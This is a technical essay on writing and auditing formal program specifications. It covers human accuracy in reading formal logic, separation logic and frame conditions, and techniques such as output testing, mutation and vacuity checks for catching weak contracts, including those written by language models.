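*The Specification Spectrum*, a post on how much a model has to guess, argues that a complete specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. It recommends testing general properties instead, and its example for a sorting function checks that each element of the result is no greater than the next. This property is short, readable and true of every correct result, but a function that always returned an empty list would also pass, because the property doesn't require the result to contain the same elements as the input.

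### How well people read formal statements

Reading a formal statement does seem easier than writing one. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested people on linear temporal logic, which describes how a system changes over time with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

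| Group | Errors in reading | Errors in writing |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 24% | 47% |

These figures support a division of labour in which models write specifications and people read them. But the formulas were only a few symbols long, and researchers who already knew the logic misread about one in seven. One common mistake concerned a formula meaning "if the red light is on, it is on three steps later". Without "always", this applies only to the first moment, but some readers took it to apply at every moment. A reviewer who makes this mistake thinks the specification is stronger than it is, and will approve one that is too weak.

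Judging whether a specification is adequate is harder than translating it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports an experiment in which 62 people read rules for robots playing capture the flag, written in a related logic, and judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed a loss. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. They tended to accept the rules, and were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. The task also required planning moves in a game, so it was harder than reading most contracts.

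A newer experiment more closely resembles reviewing a model's contract. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description and a postcondition written by a GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 model. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, and neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. Those who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed it took 97.

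In this study, a postcondition is "incorrect" only if it rejects at least one right answer, which makes it too strong. The evidence on weak postconditions, which are more dangerous, is thinner. Participants rated how fully each postcondition captured the function, and Kaufman and Murali compared the ratings for correct postconditions with the share of bugs each could detect. The correlation was 0.18. They take this as a sign that programmers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but with a correlation that low, many weak contracts will look about as complete as strong ones.

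One of the study's examples is a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Only 10% of participants noticed that one postcondition rejects some right answers. The other postcondition requires the result to be sorted, without duplicates, and made up only of elements found in both lists, and 92% called it correct. It is correct by the study's definition, but it accepts an empty result for any two lists. Experts missed the same gap in GPT-4's Dafny contract.

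Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Programmers judged 54% of cases correctly when a comment left out one of the postcondition's conditions and 63% with no comment, although Kaufman and Murali don't report that difference as significant. The programmers' confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. *Viverra* (2026) found that plain-language comments helped in a different task. Each comment stated a fact that a verifier had proved about a C program, and readers given the comments answered 8 of 10 questions about the programs more accurately. But each question concerned one of the proved facts, so a comment could come close to giving the answer. Readers could also rely on the comments being true, whereas an auditor has to decide whether a contract is the right one.

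Training may help. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students trained in ACSL rated model-written contracts about as highly as the reference ones, but nobody tested whether they would notice a mistake. The expert review of AuXSpec problems is a better test, although Wang and colleagues used only one reviewer, a member of their team who worked without help from a model. Of the 14 specification errors found, the reviewer caught 12 and failed proofs exposed the other two, so the count leaves out any error that both methods missed.

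Kaufman and Murali also asked ten developers to think aloud while judging five postconditions each. Of the 11 wrong judgements, 7 involved intuition, such as a feeling that the statement sounded right. Most developers who rejected a postcondition worked through an input that it handled wrongly, but usually only after they suspected a mistake. The developers could compare most of the easier postconditions with the description clause by clause. A contract should therefore follow the wording of the requirement where it can, as `Max` does with one guarantee for "in the list" and another for "largest". The direction of the comparison probably matters too. A reader who starts from the contract and confirms each clause will approve the weakened `Max`, because everything left in it is true. The reader would notice that "in the list" is missing by starting from the requirement and looking for a clause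 to match each part.

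## What does separation logic add for programs that share memory?

`Max` only reads its list, so its contract doesn't have to cover the rest of memory. A procedure that writes to memory needs a longer contract. Suppose the memory cells at addresses x and y hold the numbers a and b, and a procedure should swap them. The obvious postcondition is that x now holds b and y holds a. In plain Hoare logic this is too weak, because code that swaps the numbers and sets every other cell to zero also meets it. To rule out such code, the author must add a *frame condition*, which states what stays the same. Frame conditions are easy to forget because people who ask for a swap rarely mention the cells that shouldn't change.

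*Aliasing*, where two names refer to the same cell, makes this harder. Hoare's original logic had only variables, and assigning to one never changed another. Proofs could therefore rely on the *rule of constancy*: a true statement stays true after code runs if the code assigns to none of the statement's variables. *Separation Logic* (Reynolds, 2002) shows how pointers break this rule. Suppose the cell at address y holds 3, and the code writes 4 into the cell at address x. The code assigns to neither x nor y, so by the rule the cell at y should still hold 3. But if x and y are the same address, it now holds 4.

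For two cells, the author only has to require that x and y differ. Linked lists, in which each element is stored with the address of the next, need longer conditions. Reynolds gives the example of a program that reverses a list in place. Partway through, there are two lists, one already reversed and one still to do, and the loop invariant must rule out any cell reachable from both. If a third list must stay unchanged, the invariant must also ensure that it shares no cells with the other two. The number of pairs to keep separate grows quickly, from three with three lists to 45 with ten. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) call such structures "a particularly obstinate obstacle to modularity" because aliases are hard to track.

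### Points-to and "separately"

Separation logic extends Hoare logic with statements about pieces of memory. The *points-to assertion* x ↦ a describes a piece made up of one cell, at address x, with value a. The *separating conjunction* P \* Q, pronounced "P and separately Q", is true of a piece of memory that can be split into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other Q.

So x ↦ a \* y ↦ b describes two different cells. If x and y were the same address, one cell would have to be in both parts, which is impossible. In the list example, the invariant becomes one term for each list, joined by \*, so a tenth list adds one term instead of nine more pairs.

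Here is a proof of the swap, where [x] means the contents of the cell at address x, and each line in braces is true at that point in the program:

```
{ x ↦ a * y ↦ b }
t := [x];
{ (x ↦ a * y ↦ b) and t = a }
u := [y];
{ (x ↦ a * y ↦ b) and t = a and u = b }
[x] := u;
{ (x ↦ b * y ↦ b) and t = a }
[y] := t;
{ x ↦ b * y ↦ a }
```

Each write changes only one of the two terms, which is safe because \* guarantees that the cells are different. O'Hearn's later survey, also titled *Separation Logic* (2019), describes this match between updating memory and updating the formula as a central principle of the logic.

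The \* in the precondition also restricts the caller, which a reader can easily miss. It rules out swapping a cell with itself, as a sorting program might when two positions coincide. The code above would handle that case correctly, but some other code that meets the contract would not. For example, a procedure can swap 5 and 3 without temporary storage by setting x to the sum, 8, then y to 8 − 3 = 5, then x to 8 − 5 = 3. If x and y are the same cell, holding 5, the first step makes it 10 and the second makes it 0, so the number is lost. If the requirement includes swapping a cell with itself, the contract is too weak.

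### The frame rule

O'Hearn replaced the rule of constancy with the *frame rule*:

> If {P} C {Q} holds, then {P \* R} C {Q \* R} holds, provided that C does not assign to any variable that appears in R.

Let C be the swap and R be z ↦ d, a third cell. The rule gives:

> {x ↦ a \* y ↦ b \* z ↦ d} C {x ↦ b \* y ↦ a \* z ↦ d}

The third cell keeps its value even though the swap's contract doesn't include it. The same argument works for any amount of other memory.

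The frame rule is valid because a triple in separation logic guarantees more than one in Hoare's logic. It also guarantees that C, started in a piece of memory that satisfies P, never tries to use a cell outside that piece, except cells it allocates itself. Code that swaps x and y and then sets z to zero doesn't meet the swap's contract, because the write to z is an error when the memory contains only the cells x and y.

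Under the condition at the end of the rule, R must not mention t or u, because the swap assigns to them. Suppose t is 7 and the cell at z holds 7, so z ↦ t is true. The swap doesn't touch that cell, but it sets t to a, so z ↦ t becomes false unless a is also 7.

For an auditor, the main benefit is that the precondition names all the existing memory the code may use. O'Hearn's survey gives the example of a procedure that frees every node of a binary tree, with this contract:

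> {tree(r)} deletetree(r) {emp}

The assertion emp describes an empty piece of memory. An auditor can tell from this one line that the procedure uses no memory outside the tree and leaves none of the tree allocated.

The frame rule doesn't protect memory inside the precondition. A procedure that counts the elements of a list needs the list in its precondition, and in the basic logic this also lets it write to the list. If the postcondition requires only that there is still a list, the procedure may overwrite every element. An auditor should therefore check what the postcondition guarantees about each piece of memory in the precondition. Some later versions of the logic have separate read permissions.

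### Dafny's clauses and Rust's ownership

Dafny uses ordinary logic, and its `modifies` clause is the frame condition. The clause limits only writes, and by default a method may read anything. For a linked list, the clause must cover every node, so Dafny programs often keep the set of nodes in a *ghost* field, which exists only for the proof. If two lists must be separate, the contract must include the condition that their sets don't overlap. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg built *region logic* around such sets and showed that it supports a frame rule too. The clauses are explicit and use familiar notation, but the auditor must check what the sets contain, because a set with too many objects lets the code change more than it should.

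Verus gets much of the frame condition from Rust, whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. A function can change a caller's value through a *mutable reference*, and the compiler ensures that nothing else uses that value in the meantime. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, compare owning a points-to assertion to holding a mutable reference. A swap function that takes two mutable references needs no frame clause. Ordinary shared references let a function read a value without changing it.

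| Method | What limits the changes | Swapping a cell with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Hoare logic | A clause about all other cells | Allowed unless the precondition excludes it |
| Separation logic | The memory in the precondition | Excluded by \* |
| Dafny | `modifies x, y` | Allowed unless the precondition excludes it |
| Verus | Two mutable references | Rejected by the Rust compiler |

Ownership works less well for structures in which several nodes point to the same one, such as doubly linked lists. Rust programmers often build these with code marked `unsafe`, where the compiler's full guarantee no longer applies. Separation logic can provide the missing guarantee. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) explains that the RustBelt project used Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs, to prove that Rust's type system safely contains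 the unsafe code in its standard library.

### Where these contracts can still be wrong

A useful contract for a list must also say what the list contains. Authors do this with a *representation predicate*, which connects memory to a mathematical value. A simplified version of Reynolds's definition for lists is:

`list [] x` means that `x` is the null address and the list occupies no memory. `list (a followed by L) x` means that, for some address `j`, `x ↦ a, j * list L j`.

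Here x ↦ a, j describes two neighbouring cells, one for the element and one for the next address. A sorting procedure could have the contract {list L x} sort(x) {list (sorted L) x}. If the definition mistakenly has "any value" in place of a, the predicate requires only that the number of nodes equal the length of L. Since sorting doesn't change the length, a procedure that does nothing meets the contract. As with the empty `IsMax`, the mistake is in a helper definition and the contract looks fine.

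Some predicates deliberately leave out a data structure's contents. O'Hearn's `tree` doesn't mention the data in the nodes, because proving memory safety doesn't require it. But a contract that uses such a predicate may guarantee much less than the procedure's name suggests. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran et al., 2026) gives an example for VeriFast, a separation-logic verifier for C. The function `append_tail` adds a value to the end of a list, but its contract requires only a list without cycles and guarantees only that the function returns one. A function that returned the original list unchanged would also verify.

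Contracts need explicit frame conditions again when structures are meant to share memory. Reynolds has a procedure that copies a tree by copying its left branch and then its right. It also works when the branches share cells, so he tries a contract stating that the original still represents the same value and that the copy is separate from it. The procedure meets this contract, but the proof fails because the contract allows copying the left branch to rearrange cells that the right branch also uses. Reynolds has to add the condition that everything true of the memory before the call is still true afterwards.

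In some versions of the logic, including Iris, a statement that is true of one piece of memory is also true of any larger piece. This means x ↦ a \* y ↦ b implies x ↦ a, and the proof no longer has to account for the memory at y. This is harmless in a language that reclaims unused memory automatically, but in C it can hide a leak. In Iris, emp is true of every piece of memory, so a `deletetree` that did nothing would meet the contract above. VeriFast checks for leaks by default and would reject it.

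Concurrent programs add *invariants*, which describe shared memory at every moment. Kaashoek and Zeldovich explain them with a lock that protects a counter. The lock is a cell that holds 0 when free and 1 when taken, and its invariant is:

> For some v, lock ↦ v \* ((v = 0 \* P) or v = 1)

P describes the memory that the lock protects. When the lock is free, P belongs to the invariant, and a procedure that takes the lock receives P and must give it back on release. For the counter, P is the assertion that the cell `count` holds some number. A procedure that increments the counter and one that resets it to 0 both satisfy P. To specify that the counter never decreases, the author needs ghost state that records how it may change.

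The contract for taking the lock is also hard to read. Even in this simplified example, it covers five processor registers, the lock and the kernel's code. It has no ordinary postcondition, because a processor never finishes running. Instead, the caller must prove that execution stays safe after the procedure returns.

### Language models and separation logic

Kaashoek and Zeldovich largely avoid this reading problem by proving one theorem about a whole system. They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and exposed 11 bugs in the kernel. The agents helped write both the proofs and the contracts for individual functions, but the researchers designed the overall approach and were heavily involved in the specifications. An auditor can treat the function contracts as lemmas, because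 Rocq checks that the final theorem follows from them.

That theorem describes what may appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the only permitted output is `hello world` or one of a list of errors. The theorem is much easier to understand than the contract for a lock, but it doesn't require any output, so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that xv6 does respond when run in an emulator. The theorem also doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another, and it depends on a model of the hardware. The project also found a bug in the existing RISC-V part of that model.

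*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) gives people more control over the contracts. VST is a separation logic for C inside Rocq, and liblzma is a widely used compression library. Agents completed proofs for 27 functions. The longest proof is 183,268 lines, for a 338-line function. Agents could only propose changes to a contract, and a person had to approve each one. In one case, an agent reported that a loop invariant allowed a combination of states that the program could never reach. The specification's owner approved a stronger invariant, and agents then repaired the proofs in nine places.

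The contracts specify that the C code agrees with a model of the decoder written in Rocq. To check the model, Shlyakhtun and colleagues compared it with recorded runs of the C program, which led to six corrections before the corresponding proofs began. This is good evidence that the model matches the program. But if the program had a bug, correcting the model to match it would produce a misled specification, so human review still matters. The project also found that calling the decoder with no input can lead to arithmetic on null pointers, which the C standard leaves undefined. The precondition for the main decoding function excludes that call, so the proof doesn't cover it.

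The highest success rate was on a task where the model wrote no specifications. Kan and colleagues removed the proofs from four core modules of Iris, kept the experts' statements, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new proofs. It proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79% of them on the first attempt, and all 217 lemmas they selected from RustBelt. Automatic checks rejected any attempt that dropped or altered a lemma or assumed the result as an axiom. A model can therefore handle very difficult separation-logic proofs when somebody else has written the statements. Kan and colleagues say the next step is to generate specifications.

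Fan and colleagues checked both acceptance and faithfulness. They gave three models 303 C functions, with the intended behaviour written either in ordinary language or as a formal contract in one of two levels of detail. The models had one attempt at each version, for a total of 2,727 outputs. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of them, including 12% of those for concurrent functions and 11% of those for functions with loops. At least two researchers then compared each output's contract with the behaviour in the input:

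| Input | Equivalent | Stronger | Weaker | Other change | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 71% | 11% | 13% | 5% | 24.6% |
| Formal contract | 94% | 3% | 0.2% | 3% | 29.5% |
| Formal contract with extra detail | 95% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 39.9% |

Overall, 4% of the contracts were weaker than the input, but two-thirds of the inputs already contained a formal contract. When the model had to write the contract from an ordinary-language description, one in eight was weaker. The reviewers often disagreed about these cases because the descriptions were ambiguous. Fan and colleagues report acceptance and faithfulness separately, so the share of verified functions with a weakened contract is unknown. A contract could also count as equivalent by matching a weak description, as with `append_tail`.

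This study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which are now old, so its acceptance rates are a poor guide to current models. Most of the tested models' mistakes concerned VeriFast's syntax or the steps it needs to track memory, and only 6% were errors of logic. An earlier paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Generate Verifiable Specifications* (2024), was the first to test models on separation-logic specifications for a verifier of this kind.

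Comparing thousands of contracts by hand is too slow for everyday use. *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026) automates part of the checking by having coding agents write fuzz harnesses, which test each generated contract on far more executions than the program's unit tests cover.

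## How can a specification be tested before anything is proved?

A tester can try a contract on particular cases, as a programmer would test code. Each case pairs an input with an output, and the contract either permits the pair or forbids it. A contract that forbids a correct output is too strong, and one that permits an incorrect output is too weak. These tests require no proof about the code and can be run before the code is written.

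For the input [5,3,7], the right output of `Max` is 7. The outputs 5, 3, 8 and 0 are plausible mistakes: the first element, the smallest element, the maximum plus one, and the starting value of a careless loop. Here is how four contracts treat them:

| Guarantee | 7 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full contract | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 4 of 4 |
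| No element exceeds the result | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | 3 of 4 |
| The result is in the list | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | 2 of 4 |
| The result is not negative | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | 0 of 4 |

All four contracts accept 7, so checking only the correct answer doesn't distinguish them. The last contract comes from Vempaty and colleagues, who use it to show that a contract can refer to a properly named predicate and still allow 0 for this list.

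`Max` has only one right answer, so a contract that accepts any wrong output is too weak, even if it rejects the other three. The ranking also depends on which wrong outputs the tester picks. With 8, 9, 10 and 11, "no element exceeds the result" would reject none and "the result is in the list" would reject all four. A contract can also reject every wrong output tested and still be too strong. If the full contract required the result to be strictly greater than every other entry, it would still accept 7 and reject all four mistakes, but it would wrongly reject 7 for a list like [7,7].

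The tester should also evaluate the precondition and postcondition together. If the precondition of `Max` admits only lists of length one, the contract rejects none of the four mistakes, whatever the postcondition is. Misu and colleagues evaluate the two together by testing whether the precondition implies the postcondition. Their stated reason is to avoid the opposite error, in which a correct postcondition loses points on inputs that its precondition excludes.

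### Soundness and completeness

Papers usually report these results as "soundness" and "completeness", and they disagree about which is which:

| | Postcondition accepts right outputs | Postcondition rejects wrong outputs | Precondition accepts valid inputs | Precondition rejects invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriContest | Soundness | Completeness | Completeness | Soundness |
| Ye and colleagues | Completeness | Soundness | Soundness | Completeness |
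| Agarwal and colleagues | Completeness | Soundness | Completeness | Soundness |

In VeriContest, a contract is complete if it isn't too weak, while Ye and colleagues call such a contract sound. Both papers use the same term for a precondition that accepts every valid input and a postcondition that rejects every wrong output, because failing at either makes the contract too weak. Agarwal and colleagues instead apply each term to preconditions and postconditions alike, based on what the condition accepts. A figure such as "90% soundness" therefore can't be interpreted without the paper's definition.

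### Testing contracts that cannot run

A computer can evaluate both guarantees of `Max` on a given list and result. It can't do this for a contract that quantifies over infinitely many values or mentions ghost variables. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposed giving such tests to the verifier instead. The tester replaces the method's body with one that fixes the input and the output:

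```dafny
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x <= m
{
  assume {:axiom} s == [5, 3, 7];
  m := 8;
}
```

Dafny should reject this method, and accept it if the last line is `m := 7`. The `assume` statement would be a serious flaw in a real proof, but here it only selects the test input. In Hoare's notation, a contract with postcondition Q passes on the input i and the right output o if

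> {true} x := i; y := o {Q(x, y)}

holds. Lahiri then changes o in up to five ways for each test, for example by adding a small number to an integer or dropping an element from an array. The score is the fraction of changed outputs for which the triple fails.

The method exposed the gap in GPT-4's contract for the elements that two arrays have in common, which expert reviewers had labelled strong. One of its guarantees rules out duplicates. The other amounts to this, where `a[..]` stands for the elements of the array `a`:

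```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> x in a[..] && x in b[..]
```

For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the right answer is [4,5]. Dafny rejected [6], which isn't in both arrays, but it accepted [4] and [5], and the contract scored 0.6. Dropping one element from a two-element answer never produces the empty list, which this contract also accepts, but [4] was enough to reveal the problem. The repair changes one symbol in this guarantee, from "implies" to "if and only if":

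```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result <==> x in a[..] && x in b[..]
```

Now every element that is in both arrays must also be in the result.

Lahiri's tool handled 64 of the 153 contracts in the collection. With a few exceptions, contracts that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. The tool found at least two more contracts that didn't deserve their "strong" labels. One was meant to specify the largest difference between any two elements of a list, but guaranteed only that no difference exceeds the result. In three other cases, a contract labelled strong failed on a supposedly correct output because the test was wrong. Somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. When a test fails, a person therefore has to decide whether the contract or the test is wrong.

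When a verifier fails to prove that a contract accepts an output, the contract may reject that output, or the solver may just not have been able to finish the proof. Lahiri counts a failed proof as a rejection only if the contract has already passed with every right output. The proofs for right and wrong outputs differ in a single value, so he expects the solver to handle both or neither. Some contracts don't pass even with right outputs because the proofs are too hard for the solver. For example, to confirm that 97 is prime from a definition that uses "for all", the solver has to try every number up to 96. Misu and colleagues also try to prove that the contract forbids the output, and they exclude cases from the score when neither proof succeeds.

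The problem is worse in a proof assistant, and it lowered even the experts' scores in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* The experts also wrote a second set of specifications that avoided recursive functions, which Rocq can execute. These specifications were longer, harder to read and much harder to prove on test cases, so a specification with executable parts is easier to read and test.

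In 2026, Lahiri reported that a system for Rust had used such scores to filter machine-written specifications and proofs before training on them. The system's proof accuracy was 3.6 times that of GPT-4o given no examples, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the filter from that of the training.

Another kind of test checks for all the wrong outputs for one input at once. Dafny verifies a caller using only the contract of the method it calls, so a caller can run `Max` on [5,3,7] and assert that the result is 7. Dafny can prove this only if the contract permits no other output. Lahiri decided against using this test as a score. It gives no credit to a nearly precise contract, and it fails when several outputs are correct, such as [4,5] and [5,4] for a method that returns common elements.

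Tests are necessary because a program may verify against any of several contracts. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a weak, an overly strong and a correct postcondition for one method on different attempts. The method's body verified against all three, and only the tests exposed the two bad ones. The paper's tool also keeps a set of tests that should fail. Once a program verifies, the tool switches these on one at a time, and if Dafny still accepts the file, the model has to try again.

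### Turning a postcondition into a program

Running a test is faster than writing a proof, and the result is less ambiguous. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built Post2Exe, which translates a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program. The program checks whether the postcondition accepts a given input and output. They used it to check their benchmark of 1,006 programming contest problems, each with a description, a specification, working code and a proof.

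Each problem has about 250 correct input-output pairs on average and more than 2,000 incorrect ones. To make the incorrect pairs, a language model first writes five subtly broken versions of the working code, and the researchers keep those that fail some tests but not all. A second tool makes small changes to the code, such as swapping an operator. If these methods don't yield enough incorrect outputs, a script alters the correct ones directly. The first method adds the most realism because the model has to choose from a list of errors that programmers actually make.

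People had already reviewed the specifications before Post2Exe ran. At least two experts looked at each machine-built problem, and a review took about seven minutes on average. In total, Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications:

| How they found the fault | Specifications corrected |
|---|---|
| Expert review of the machine-built problems | 45 |
| Post2Exe | 60 |
| Manual review of postconditions that Post2Exe can't convert | 13 |
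| Separate review of preconditions by two experts | 14 |

About 7% of the 854 postconditions that Post2Exe could convert and check were too weak, even after expert review. One was for finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, where the answer is [−1,−1] if the number is absent. The postcondition had clauses for results equal to −1 and for results of at least 0, but it didn't require a result to be one or the other, so it accepted [−9,−8].

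Another problem asks how many burgers of two sizes will use up a given supply of tomato and cheese slices. The specification restricted the supplies when the answer had two entries, but it allowed an empty answer when a solution existed. Two reviewers disagreed about whether this was a fault. The repair was again to change "implies" to "if and only if".

Claude Opus 4.7's attempt at the array problem shows why testing the code is not enough. The model wrote and proved a correct binary search, and the code passed every test. But its only postcondition was that the result has length 2. Post2Exe rejected this postcondition because a wrong pair of positions also satisfies it.

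On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that passed all the checks for 57% of VeriContest's problems, and Claude Opus 4.7 did for 27%. Syntax errors caused 72% of GPT-5.5's failures, and about 83% of its specifications that parsed passed. The benchmark's low scores for proofs are out of date. In October 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 of the benchmark's theorems after they were translated into Lean, at a median cost of $1.20 each.

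Runnable tests can't check every specification. In the same project, researchers restated the specifications for all 1,007 problems in a September 2026 version of the benchmark and ran them on the benchmark's tests, which could validate only 658. The tests didn't finish for 169 others, and an agent compared each of those with the original. Another 178 either had quantifiers that the check couldn't enumerate or had no tests. The researchers reviewed a sample of 40 of these and found no errors, but the other 138 were neither tested nor reviewed.

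The specifications that most need testing are often the hardest to run. Post2Exe failed to convert 5% of the postconditions for LeetCode's easy problems, 18% for its hard ones, and 41% for the harder problems from Codeforces, another contest site. Yes-or-no problems are tested less thoroughly because each input has only one wrong output. Post2Exe also doesn't test preconditions, so Xie and colleagues try to prove them equivalent to a reference and have a person compare them when the proof fails.

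For existing software, a specification can be tested against the program's behaviour. *P³* (2026) requires a Lean specification to accept what a project's reference implementation does on the project's test cases. It then modifies the implementation and counts how many of the behaviour-changing modifications the specification rejects. If the reference implementation has a bug that the tests exercise, this procedure will favour a specification that allows the bug.

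### Checks that need no examples

Some faults show up without a single right or wrong output. The simplest is a precondition that no input satisfies, like the mistyped one for `Max` that demands a non-empty list with fewer than one element. A tester can ask Dafny to derive a contradiction from it:

```dafny
lemma NoSuchList(s: seq<int>)
  requires |s| > 0 && |s| < 1
  ensures false
{}
```

If Dafny accepts this lemma, no list satisfies the precondition, and every proof that relies on it is vacuous. Silva and colleagues test for the same problem by adding `assert false` to the end of a check that has already verified. They warn that if the assertion fails to verify, this proves little, since the solver may have missed a contradiction. If the precondition accepts a specific input, such as [5,3,7], then it can be satisfied.

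In mathematics, a tester may not have such an example. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check for theorems in a proof assistant that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The project added this check after formalizing a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, from a standard reference on mathematical functions. Its hypotheses about the order and completeness of the zeros were contradictory. The formal statement had passed an earlier faithfulness check, which translated it back into ordinary language.

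Single clauses can be vacuous too. Suppose a model adds this guarantee to `Max`:

```dafny
ensures |s| == 0 ==> m == 0
```

The clause containing `m == 0` seems to specify what happens for an empty list, but it never applies because the precondition excludes empty lists. Replacing `m == 0` with anything else would make no difference. The same problem occurs in *model checking*, which explores the states that a system can reach. For example, "Every request eventually gets an answer" is true of a system that never receives a request. Finding such cases is usually called *vacuity detection*, which *Containment Verification* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues.

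A tester can check whether a clause matters by deleting it and seeing which new outputs the contract then permits. For `Max`, deleting either of the original guarantees permits new outputs, but deleting the clause about empty lists changes nothing.

Another quick check is to replace the method's body with something trivial and see whether it verifies. If the method should return the maximum of a list, returning 0 satisfies the contract "the result is not negative", so that contract fails the check. The contract "no element exceeds the result" passes, because neither 0 nor the first element satisfies it for every list, yet it is still too weak because it permits the maximum plus one. Trivial programs expose only the weakest contracts, so testing the others requires programs that are nearly right.

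A tester can also check whether expected consequences follow from the contract. One natural expectation is that two calls with the same list return the same number:

```dafny
method OneAnswer(s: seq<int>)
  requires |s| > 0
{
  var m := Max(s);
  var n := Max(s);
  assert m == n;
}
```

Dafny ignores the body of `Max` when it checks this assertion, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract allows a single answer. The full contract does, but the clause "no element exceeds the result" isn't enough by itself. If the author reversed the comparison by mistake, so that the contract described the minimum, the assertion would still hold, because the minimum is also unique. A second assertion, `s[0] <= m`, would then fail. Small statements like these, sometimes called *sanity lemmas*, cover every input, and each is easier for a reader to judge than a long contract.

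### Mutating the program and the contract

A systematic way to get nearly right programs is to make many small changes to a correct one. Programmers have long done this to test their test suites. If a test suite still passes after a change that breaks the program, it is missing a test. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies the idea to contracts. It changes the code of a verified Dafny program, leaves the contract alone and runs the verifier. If the changed program still verifies, the contract may be too weak. For the common-elements method, deleting the block that adds elements to the result leaves a program that always returns an empty list, and that program verifies against GPT-4's contract.

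Amaral and colleagues generated 118,458 changed programs from 794 originals. On average, the specifications in a file rejected 82% of the changes. Of the 30,459 changed programs that still verified, they inspected 284 by hand, all with changes to methods that have postconditions. This took one person eight hours:

| What the inspection found | Changed programs |
|---|---|
| Same behaviour as the original | 157 |
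| Evidence of a weak specification | 77 |
| No clear conclusion | 50 |

The 77 led to five weak specifications. One is the contract for a method that inserts a value into a search tree. It guarantees that the result is still a search tree, but not that the tree contains the value.

More than half of the inspected changes were harmless, and such changes are hard to avoid. In `Max`, replacing `s[i] > m` with `s[i] >= m` makes the loop overwrite m with an equal number, so the results stay the same and the program rightly verifies. Loop invariants can instead make a contract look stronger than it is. Suppose the contract of `Max` has lost `m in s`, but a loop invariant still requires m to occur in the scanned part. If a change makes the loop store `s[i] + 1`, Dafny rejects it because of the invariant, even though the contract permits the result. Amaral and colleagues count invariants as part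 of the specification, so their 82% can overstate what the contracts alone would catch.

A later tool by Silva and colleagues, which builds on MutDafny, removes the harmless changes automatically. It runs the original and changed programs on the same generated inputs and reports a contract as weak only if the outputs differ. Anyone can recheck the certificate it produces, which consists of two programs that both verify against the contract and an input on which their outputs differ. For a strong contract, the certificate is instead a proof like `OneAnswer`. The tool settled 3,570 of 3,910 methods without help.

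These certificates contradict many existing labels. In one benchmark labeled by a language model, 70% of the specifications marked strong in single-method files were weak. In another, labeled by people, about one in ten were. "Weak" here means only that the contract permits more than one output for some input, so someone still has to compare the certificate with the requirement. This is much easier than judging a formula, because the certificate gives a concrete input and two different results.

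The tester can change the contract instead of the code. Amaral and colleagues describe an earlier tool, IronSpec, that strengthens a specification and checks whether the original code still verifies. If it does, the code does more than the contract requires, and the author may have forgotten a guarantee. IronSpec found two faults in 14 methods this way. But code usually does more than its contract requires. For example, a version of `between` might always return the lower bound plus one. A contract that specified this result would verify, but it would rule out other answers that the requirement allows.

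### What nobody thought to try

Tests can miss an error in a specification if the tester has the same misunderstanding. Agarwal and colleagues describe a problem in which a program must pair up numbers so that no pair has a common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that requires only that the numbers in each pair are not both even. It rejects (2,4) and (6,10) but accepts (3,6), which share the factor 3. A tester who also overlooked odd common factors would write only tests that this specification passes.

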